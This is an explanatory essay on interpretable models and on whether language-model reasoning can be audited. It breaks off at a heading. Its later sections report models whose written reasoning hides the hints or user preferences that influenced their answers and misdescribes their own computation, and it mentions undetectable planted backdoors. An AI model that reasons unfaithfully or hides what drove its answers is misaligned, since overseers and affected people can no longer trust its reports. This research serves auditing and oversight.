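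Medical training does not guarantee that someone can read a graph. In *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025), 32 clinicians were 50% accurate on two kinds of patient survival plot before they received any teaching. These plots only summarize data, but they are about as hard to read as the curves in a decision model.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists using a tool for additive models and the standard software for SHAP. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, despite their technical training. The additive model was a white box algorithm, so the over-trust was not limited to explanations of black boxes.

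Piltaver and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for auditing, because they gave data-mining experts and students the same four tasks:

| Task | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 99% correct | about three times as many errors |
| Explain a classification | 96% | 83% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a stated rule | about equal | about equal |
| Discover something new about unusual cases | 89% | 64% |

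The third task is the most like an audit, and the students did it as well as the experts. The experts' advantage was largest when people had to find something without being given a rule to check. The trees were small and covered a familiar subject, so the students might have fallen behind on a harder model.

### What a reviewer would need

None of these experiments had professional auditors check a decision model against a written standard, so any conclusions drawn from them about a reviewer's work are inferences.

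If students can check a stated rule as well as experts can, an organization could give much of the routine checking to people with modest training, provided that someone has written the standard as specific claims. "Check that no applicant with low debts and no missed payments is refused" is a better instruction than "review the model". Experienced people who know the subject would still have to do the open-ended reading, to catch faults that nobody thought to list, such as the asthma pattern.

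Results from the third apartment experiment suggest that reviewers of individual decisions could benefit from writing down their own judgment before looking at the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend this, along with automatic warnings about unusual cases and hiding the model's internals until the user asks for them. They tested the warnings only on apartments they already knew were unusual. A real system would have to detect such cases itself, and reviewers might be less careful when no warning appeared.

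Software should also answer the questions that people answer badly, such as whether lower debts would have changed a decision, and remove redundant facts from decision tree paths. Simplifying the model itself is riskier. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which reduced financial models to scorecards and tallies, warns that being easier to read does not make a simplified version faithful to the original.

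Reviewers who replay a model's decisions by hand need enough time and some allowance for mistakes. The experts in Piltaver and colleagues' survey took a median of 13 seconds to classify a case and were wrong 1% of the time. At that rate, replaying 300 decisions would take a little over an hour and produce about three errors. If the lender must never depart from its rule, three errors are enough to make a compliant lender appear to have broken it. A second reader would catch most of these errors, and a program that replays the decisions would avoid them.

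An organization could choose reviewers by planting a few known faults in a copy of the model, such as a reversed sign or a wrong threshold, and counting how many each reviewer finds. Self-reported confidence would be a poor way to choose them. The apartment experiments used extra bathrooms in a similar test, and the results surprised the researchers.

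## The argument for readable models in high-stakes decisions

People who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes, as many participants did in the apartment experiments. Rudin nevertheless argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. The argument has three premises:

- People need to be able to check high-stakes decisions.
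- Explanations of a black box are not completely faithful to it, so checking them is no substitute for checking the model.
- A readable model with about the same accuracy usually exists.

If all three are true, an organization that chooses a black box makes its decisions harder to check and gets nothing in return. If the two models are equally accurate, being even slightly easier to check is a reason to prefer the readable one. If the black box is more accurate, the readable model is the better choice only if being able to check it is worth the additional mistakes it will make.

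Rudin describes two problems with COMPAS that checking can catch. The first is typing errors. Staff enter more than 130 factors for each defendant, and if they get 1% of the entries wrong at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. For a rule that uses only age, sex and prior offenses, the figure is about 3%. The second problem is that COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know that the score leaves it out. They could see this immediately in a published rule.

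### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin objects to explaining black box models because any such explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it matched the model in every respect, it would be the same model in a readable form, and nobody would need the black box. A surrogate model that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the black box's output in the other 10%, and a person reading an explanation can't tell which group their case belongs to.

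A surrogate can match the original model's prediction in every case and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict arrests use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, a surrogate that uses race could imitate the predictions well and wrongly give being black as the reason for a predicted arrest. Rudin accuses the news organization ProPublica of a similar mistake. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, although COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

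The argument is convincing for explanations that try to reproduce a whole model. It doesn't show that an explanation of one decision must be wrong, because a statement can be true without being complete. "You missed a payment, and that is always enough for a refusal" is true of the loan model but describes only part of it. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out too much to be useful. In one example, an explanation of an image network's output highlights the parts of a photograph that support the label "Siberian husky", and almost the same parts are highlighted for the label "transverse flute". The highlighting shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

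*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can be good enough for its purpose. It can give doctors a working understanding of a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and the system, and help doctors justify their decisions. Researchers can test the first two benefits by experiment. The third is more doubtful, because a doctor who relies on an unfaithful explanation may give a patient a reason that played no part in the model's output.

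Rudin accepts that explanations can help to find faults. A neural network for chest x-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. According to Rudin, even an explanation of a black box would have exposed this. So the premise holds mainly when someone offers an explanation as proof that a model is sound.

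### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The premise that readable models can match black boxes is the most surprising of the three, and Rudin offers a mathematical reason to expect it. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives the standard definition:

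R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the class of models considered, L(f) is the expected error of model f, f* is the model in F with the smallest expected error, and θ is the extra error one is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 21% of the time.

The size of the Rashomon set depends on how much chance, or noise, there is in the outcomes. The loan model's three yes-or-no features define eight kinds of applicant, each of which can be approved or refused, so there are 256 possible rules. Suppose that all eight kinds are equally common, θ is five percentage points, and there is no noise, so everyone the loan model refuses would have defaulted and everyone it approves repays. A rule that treats even one kind of applicant differently is then wrong at least 12.5% of the time,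 which is more than θ allows, so the Rashomon set contains only the loan model.

Now suppose that 60% of the applicants in each group the loan model refuses would default, and 40% in each group it approves. The loan model is still the best rule, but it is wrong 40% of the time. Changing the decision for one group raises the error in that group from 40% to 60%, which adds only 2.5 points to the overall error. A rule can therefore differ from the loan model on up to two groups and stay in the set, which now has 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 members. One of them, "refuse anyone who has missed a payment", is simpler than the loan model and has an error of 42.5%.

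Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes how noise also makes complex models trained on limited data do worse on new cases, which leads analysts to use simpler classes of model. A larger share of the models in those classes are about equally good.

For large classes of models, the argument is geometric. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. Any ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set therefore contains at least one simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls it can hold. A larger set can hold more balls.

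The argument depends heavily on the assumption that there is always a simple model close to the complex ones. "Simple" can mean a polynomial of lower degree, which a person may still be unable to read. If no readable model comes close to the complex ones, even a huge Rashomon set may not contain one. The theory is therefore a reason to look for a readable model, but only a comparison on real data can show whether one exists.

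A large Rashomon set can also cause problems for the people affected, because models in the same set can make conflicting predictions (*On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, 2024). In the noisy loan example, the best rule refuses applicants with high debts, a new job and no missed payment, while the simpler rule grants them a loan, although the two rules are almost equally accurate overall. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find most sensible, but a lender could also choose the one that best serves its own interests.

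### The three-rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which requires an expensive license, and the free three-rule list that CORELS found in the Broward County data. Yet the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on that data.

This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence against complex models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it is secret rather than complicated. The comparison shows that the secret formula was no more accurate than a very short public one, not whether a large neural network could have beaten both. Rudin does cite studies in which readable models predicted further crimes about as accurately as standard machine learning methods, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

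### Comparisons on tables of data

Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, and this view is still common. A 2016 funding announcement from DARPA, the US defense research agency, illustrated it with a graph of accuracy against explainability. Rudin points out that the graph had no units and was not based on data.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, was one of those who disagreed with Breiman's 2001 paper. In a reply that Rudin quotes, he reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and that nothing he added improved on the basic scorecard. The scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman called this an exception.

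Later cases suggest that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize for it, and Rudin reports that readable models were as accurate on the data as black boxes. The additive model for pneumonia was likewise at least as accurate as a random forest. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to read the models, because engineers could comment on them and help the team correct the data and drop false assumptions.

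Rudin and Carlson (2019) write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that nearly all methods perform about equally well on most kinds of problem, and that deep learning keeps a clear lead mainly in computer vision. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) built an additive model in which a small neural network learns the curve for each factor. The model predicted insurance claims better than other methods, including black boxes, in most of their tests.

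Many of these results come from people who were promoting readable models. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers introducing a new method can unintentionally favor it in their comparisons. Rudin makes the same complaint about black boxes, because journals often reject papers with little or no gain in accuracy and researchers may tune the older methods in their comparisons less carefully.

Billa and colleagues' own 2026 study avoids this problem because they were not introducing a method. They tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and ordinary linear models were among the weakest. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines led slightly, but most of the other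 methods were too close to rank. An organization making yes-or-no decisions may therefore have several readable methods to choose from, though it would have to test them on its own data.

But the study did not include any black boxes, so it doesn't show whether readable models match them. In the study, a method that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, extra computing and staff time cost less than a flawed model.

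How strictly one defines "readable" also matters. *How Simple Can It Get?* starts with a formula that uses every feature in a financial dataset, keeps only the most important features, and then turns those into a point score. The table gives the PR-AUC for each version, which is 1 if the model ranks every bad case above every good one and about the share of bad cases in the data if the ranking is random.

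| What the model predicts | Random ranking | Full formula | Fewer features | Point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.329 |
| Credit card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.303 |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.333 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.018 |

Dropping features barely reduced accuracy, even when the loan formula went from 42 features to seven. The point scores did much worse because they reduced each measurement to "high" or "low". The researchers split every measurement at its median instead of looking for the best cutoff, so a carefully designed point score might do much better. Still, repeatedly simplifying a model may eventually make it less accurate.

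### Images, sound and free text

The claim that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes is weakest when the inputs are raw images, sound or text. In a table of loan data, each column has a meaning, so a short rule about the columns is meaningful too. A single pixel means nothing, and a rule that used only five pixels would be useless.

Another reason, according to Rudin, is that many of these tasks have little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't depend on chance, so a good enough model can be right almost every time, and far fewer models may be nearly as good as the best. Very complex neural networks dominate both vision and language. This reason doesn't cover every case. Predicting from a scan whether a patient will be alive in five years is a noisy problem, and it may well have many equally good models, but all of them may be unreadable.

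Rudin's group has tried to build readable image models by adding a layer of prototypes to a neural network. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the species with the highest total. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can check the sum and look at the matching pictures, but a neural network still computes how similar two parts are. Such a model is more readable than an ordinary image network, but it is not a white box algorithm in the sense used for the loan model.

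People can sometimes avoid the problem by turning raw material into named features. The New York data included free text that dispatchers had typed into trouble tickets, and the most accurate models the team found were short ones with meaningful features. But someone also has to check how the features were made. If a language model reads a loan applicant's letter and records "unstable employment", the scoring rule may be clear even though the most important judgment was made inside a black box.

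### Reliability without readability

Some philosophers think people don't need to be able to follow a high-stakes decision as long as the method has been shown to work. Their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons had a plausible theory for removing as much tissue as possible in breast cancer operations, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If good evidence of results matters more than a convincing explanation, then choosing a less accurate model because people can read it will harm patients. For instance, a readable model that finds 85 of every 100 tumors would miss five more than a black box that finds 90.

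Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that doctors may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build readable ones, because a tool can't help patients if their doctors ignore its advice. Their argument depends on what doctors do in practice, though, and laypeople in the apartment experiments did not follow a model more closely when they could see its calculation.

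Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the most developed account of reliability as an alternative. He calls it computational reliabilism and first developed it for computer simulations, partly in joint work with Formanek. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs in most of the cases it is meant for. Durán groups the evidence for reliability into three kinds:

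- technical performance, such as validation against real data and low error rates
- scientific practice, such as whether the concepts and theories built into the algorithm are sound
- the judgment of the wider community, including attempts to replicate the results

Durán does not think high accuracy is enough to make a model reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals". It had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, as one would expect if the original had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no theory of crime justifies inferring criminality from a face. He adds that inspecting the network's inner workings would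 not have helped, since this would show only how it reached its high score.

The pneumonia network is a harder case for reliabilism because it was accurate and based on sensible medical data. A reliabilist can fairly reply that it was reliable only for predicting deaths under normal care, and that the hospitals would have needed separate evidence before using it to decide whom to admit. But testing that use directly could have meant sending patients with asthma home to see what happened, whereas reading the asthma rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

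In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a more practical view, arguing that opacity is a problem in medicine when it threatens either of two goals: that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and that doctors and models make good decisions together. The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" failed to meet the first goal, because a hospital with different equipment could not expect the same accuracy. Testing the network in every new hospital might reveal a drop in accuracy, but only after the hospital had collected enough outcomes.

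Some also object that "interpretable" is too vague to be a useful requirement, and that organizations should test directly for what they care about, such as safety and fairness. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field, and proposes that each field write its own. Laub and colleagues did this for insurance pricing. Their requirements include an exact description of how each factor affects the price and a limit on the number of factors. Direct tests are valuable too, but they would probably have missed an unexpected fault such as the asthma pattern.

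Who makes the final decision also affects how far reliability can replace readability. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against requiring explanations in medicine and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. A doctor can order another test when a black box gives a surprising result, but a patient whose treatment depends on the output alone doesn't have that protection.

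### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

Critics of Rudin's position also object that it holds machines to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and she may think of her stated reasons for refusing a loan only after she has decided. The critics argue that if society accepts her decisions, it should not reject an equally accurate model for being opaque.

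Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check lends some support to this objection. The city dropped the model over signs of bias and went back to caseworkers who had shown similar bias in the city's own tests. In some ways, even a black box is easier to examine than a person. An auditor can submit the same application to a model a thousand times with small changes, but this would not work with a loan officer, who would remember the first one.

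One reply is that a model's mistakes can spread much further than a person's. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants she sees, and a colleague at another branch might decide differently. If a bank uses one faulty model everywhere, applicants get the same wrong answer at every branch. People can also notice that a case is unusual and ask about something that isn't on the form, while a model uses only the features it has.

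The stronger reply is that a lender can often choose a readable model with little loss of accuracy, whereas no employer can choose a loan officer whose thoughts are open to inspection. It is therefore fair to expect the lender to choose the readable model, even though people can't meet the same standard. This reply fails where the readable model is clearly less accurate. The fair comparison is then between the black box and whoever would otherwise decide, and if the black box makes fewer mistakes, insisting on readability could leave people worse off.

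### Making vendors look for a readable model

Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would bar organizations from deploying a black box if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether any gain was worth it. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but acknowledges that some may exist. Rudin also warns that applying the strict rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part in useful projects.

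The weaker rule suits the evidence better, since the gap in accuracy varies by task and can be known only by testing. But the vendor would choose the readable model for the comparison and have little reason to choose a good one. On the loan default data, it could truthfully report that a point score reached only 0.329 without mentioning that a seven-feature formula had reached 0.885. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but that would work only if outsiders had the data to build a better model themselves.

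## Whether the reasoning of a language model can be reviewed

If a law required vendors to compare their black box with a readable model, the makers of language models could truthfully report that no readable model performs nearly as well as theirs on free text. Language models can also write out reasons, which seems to be an advantage over other black boxes. A language model that decided loan applications might write a page of careful argument before refusing one, and a reviewer would naturally start with that page.

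### Why written reasoning is not a trace

Researchers call a language model's written reasoning a chain of thought. It is part of the model's output, not a record of the operations that produced that output. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it writes, and none of them appear in the chain of thought. A person who checked one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 2,500 years to work through a single token.

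The reasoning text plays a part in the computation. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use written steps as notes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gives two explanations for why writing out steps improves answers. The steps may hold facts and intermediate results that the model uses later, or the extra tokens may simply give it more computation. The paper's evidence favors the first explanation. But most of the computation happens between one token and the next, and the text doesn't show it.

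*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the changes in a model's internal states and the text it produces. The two may not match. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, and a model can receive that reward whether or not its text describes how it reached the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that written reasoning should meet to count as an explanation. Its example is a model that calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model finds that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

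- Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer has to depend on the steps. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies the 32 without mentioning the line, the geometry was not the reason for its answer.
- The steps have to include every important cause, though not every internal calculation.
- The reasoning has to be sound by the standards of its subject.

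The fourth condition, soundness, fits badly with the others because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can itself reason incorrectly, and say that soundness is not a strict requirement.

Models sometimes break these conditions even when they get the right answer. For example, a model calculating a triangle's perimeter may write that the third side is 16 cm, use 13 cm in the next step without comment, and correctly give 30 cm. A person who followed the written steps would get 33 cm.

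### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can't directly compare a model's written reasoning with the billions of multiplications it performs, so they add something meant to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) explains one way to score such a test. Researchers take questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to that wrong answer, they calculate the share in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If 40 out of 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

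The main test of whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer is a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign of fuller disclosure. In another part of the study, training led models to exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

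Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

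These rates are less precise than they look, because someone has to judge what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference that large can change the ranking of models with similar scores, but it cannot explain a gap of 50 points.

Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the final answers could also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most things. Either way, a refused applicant who sees only the final answer gets much less information than a reviewer who has the whole chain of thought.

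Whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer also depends on where the model got the information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models received clues to the user's views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails. When an answer matched those views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to them.

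All 15 models disclosed this less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material instead of reading a summary. Some answers may have matched the user's views by chance, although the researchers counted only cases where the same model took no clear side without the clue. A language model that decided loans would probably get much of its information through tools, from bank statements and credit files.

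Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests with planted hints can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. But models also give unfaithful reasoning without such hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful on the whole, but not entirely.

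### Which written steps matter

Researchers have also tested models by changing the reasoning instead of the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which they cut chains of thought short or inserted errors. When the answer stayed the same, as it often did, the missing or corrupted steps could not have been essential to it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step separately. They had the model finish its reasoning 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from the point just after it. The step's importance is

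P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that looked almost interchangeable. Its remark that it might have misplaced a point raised the probability of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, while its remark that it might have made an error in the problem setup made no difference.

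Much of the text in these experiments made little difference to the answer. In 61% of responses from a small model with its reasoning mode on, the chance of a correct answer was above 50% before the first written step and stayed above 50% throughout. On the hardest competition problems, though, almost every response had at least one step that mattered. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a model does more of its computation in the written steps when the problem requires a lot of computation. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a judgment that the model could make without it.

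Readers can't reliably pick out the important steps in a model's reasoning from the text alone. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to try, the models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Models trained for the task did reasonably well on responses with wrong answers but poorly on those with right answers. Resampling does identify the important steps, but it has to be done by computer, since a response with 300 steps would need about 15,000 continuations.

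A reviewer can still use the reasoning as a list of claims to test. If the written reasoning for a loan refusal relies on a missed payment, the reviewer can remove the missed payment or change the applicant's birthplace, resubmit the application, and see how often the decision changes. Many developers skip this check. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model computed or as a safeguard. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

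### Recovering the structure afterwards

Researchers can also examine a model's internal values through circuit tracing. They break the values down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, and draw an attribution graph, a map of how the features influenced one another for a particular prompt.

Barez and colleagues describe two cases where a model's account of its reasoning did not match such a graph. Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined features for exact addition with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In the other case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backward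 from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8.

Someone who read only the text would have missed both. But an attribution graph is also a post-hoc explanation, and it covers only one prompt. Its quality depends on how well the features describe the model. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, can find different ones when trained with different random seeds. On some tests, autoencoders with random components do as well as fully trained ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use these results to argue against explaining models after training, though they are also promoting their own alternative.

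The problem remains when researchers put the internal values into words. In a newer method, the natural-language autoencoder, they score a description by how well the internal values can be reconstructed from it. A description can identify an internal state without explaining what that state does, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the trainer of certain networks can plant behavior that nobody can reliably detect by examining the weights, even with complete access to them.

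### Training for simpler structure

Developers can train a network to be easier to interpret instead of trying to untangle a finished one. In a sparse network, training forces most of the connection weights to zero. Each unit then depends on few others, and the circuit for a task may be small enough to draw. However, a sparse network can usually do less than a dense one of the same size.

*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) tried a milder constraint on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. The constraint left the connections in place but penalized attention that crossed the boundaries between phrases. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

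| Penalty | Perplexity | Attention that respected phrase boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 |
| Mostly in the last layers | 7.87 | 0.194 |
| Equal in every layer | 9.27 | 0.509 |

Diederich emphasizes that the middle version predicts text almost as well as the original, with a perplexity only 4% higher. But that version gained little of the intended structure, and the version with much more structure had a perplexity 22% higher. The experiment was small, with a model trained on a single book, and it measured where attention went, not whether anyone could follow the model better.

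### A language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs built readable parts into a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues describe. Most of it is an ordinary neural network with about 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, developers added a layer that divides the network's internal state into concepts:

1. The main network turns the text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state.
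2. A small network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how active each of 33,732 named concepts is. Another does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels.
3. The layer keeps up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. Each has its own fixed list of numbers, which the layer multiplies by the concept's activity.
4. Whatever part of the hidden state these concepts do not account for becomes the residual.
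5. The final layer converts the concepts and the residual into a score for every possible token.

The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for a token y splits exactly into parts:

score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The contribution of one concept is its activity times a fixed weight for that token. Suppose a model of this kind is choosing between "refuse" and "approve" for a loan. The numbers here are invented:

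| Part | Contribution to "refuse" | Contribution to "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Late payments" (activity 0.9; weights 2.0 and −1.0) | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| "Household debt" (activity 0.5; weights 1.2 and 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Score** | **3.6** | **0.0** |

If these are the only two options, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "refuse" a probability of 97%. Setting the activity of "late payments" to zero changes the scores to 1.8 and 0.9, which lowers that probability to 71%. A person can check this arithmetic with a calculator, as with the points in the loan model.

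The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were useless. The value of the breakdown depends on how small the residual is and whether the concepts are named correctly.

### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues make these requirements explicit. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training produces all of the following:

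- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. The weights of a LIME surrogate are not.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes a variable. In the example, it predicts that removing "late payments" lowers the score for "refuse" by 1.8, and it does.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of change.
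- Interpretation: the name of each variable accurately describes what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

Steerling-8B meets the first two conditions by design in its concept layer, but agreement is exact only there. When the researchers added a concept to earlier layers to steer the model's output, the effects were much less predictable. After the main phase of training, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers applied them. Further training that included such interventions improved the results.

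Steerling-8B was trained to fill in blanks, so a text with a missing word resembles its training data, whereas many of the inputs that SHAP creates for other models do not resemble theirs. However, Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients to explain which input words mattered, and this method also runs the model on blends of a word and a blank that never occur in real text. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on the limits of such attributions may therefore still apply to this part of the explanation.

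Software built the concept library by tagging millions of passages and grouping the tags, and a language model named the groups. To test whether people could interpret the concepts, the researchers showed nine people the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, the person thought the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% the person called them incoherent. In a second test with 34 concepts, people thought the library's names fitted the words slightly better than names other people had written (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

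Those tests concern the library, which existed before the model. For the model itself, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This is good evidence that most names are roughly right, but an auditor would want to check the particular concepts behind a decision.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, both named and unnamed, account for 87.6% of the output, or 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. In the loan example, this coverage is 92% for "refuse", but the named concepts account for only 67%.

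### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept can contribute exactly what the explanation reports and still mislead the reader if it also encodes something else. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage, and give the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. If "late payments" also encoded birthplace, it could act as a proxy for birthplace in the loan decision. The table would still show 1.8 points for late payments, and the reader would have no reason to suspect that birthplace was involved.

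The developers tried to prevent this in several ways. Early in training, they often replaced the model's estimates of the concepts with the correct labels, so that the final layer could not learn to rely on extra information in the estimates. They later phased this out because no labels are available when people use the model. They also penalized overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during the second phase of training, then rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

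Even a low value would not rule out leakage, because the measure does not check whether a concept matches its name. To test for leakage in the loan decision, an auditor could take applicants with identical payment records and check whether the activity of "late payments" differs by birthplace.

Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable." The concept layer has about 4% of the parameters. A reader can see that "late payments" had an activity of 0.9, but the main network that calculated this number is as hard to follow as any other. With up to 160 concepts per token, a reply of 300 tokens could also have 48,000 contributions to read, so the software adds them up over whole passages.

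### What the concept layer costs

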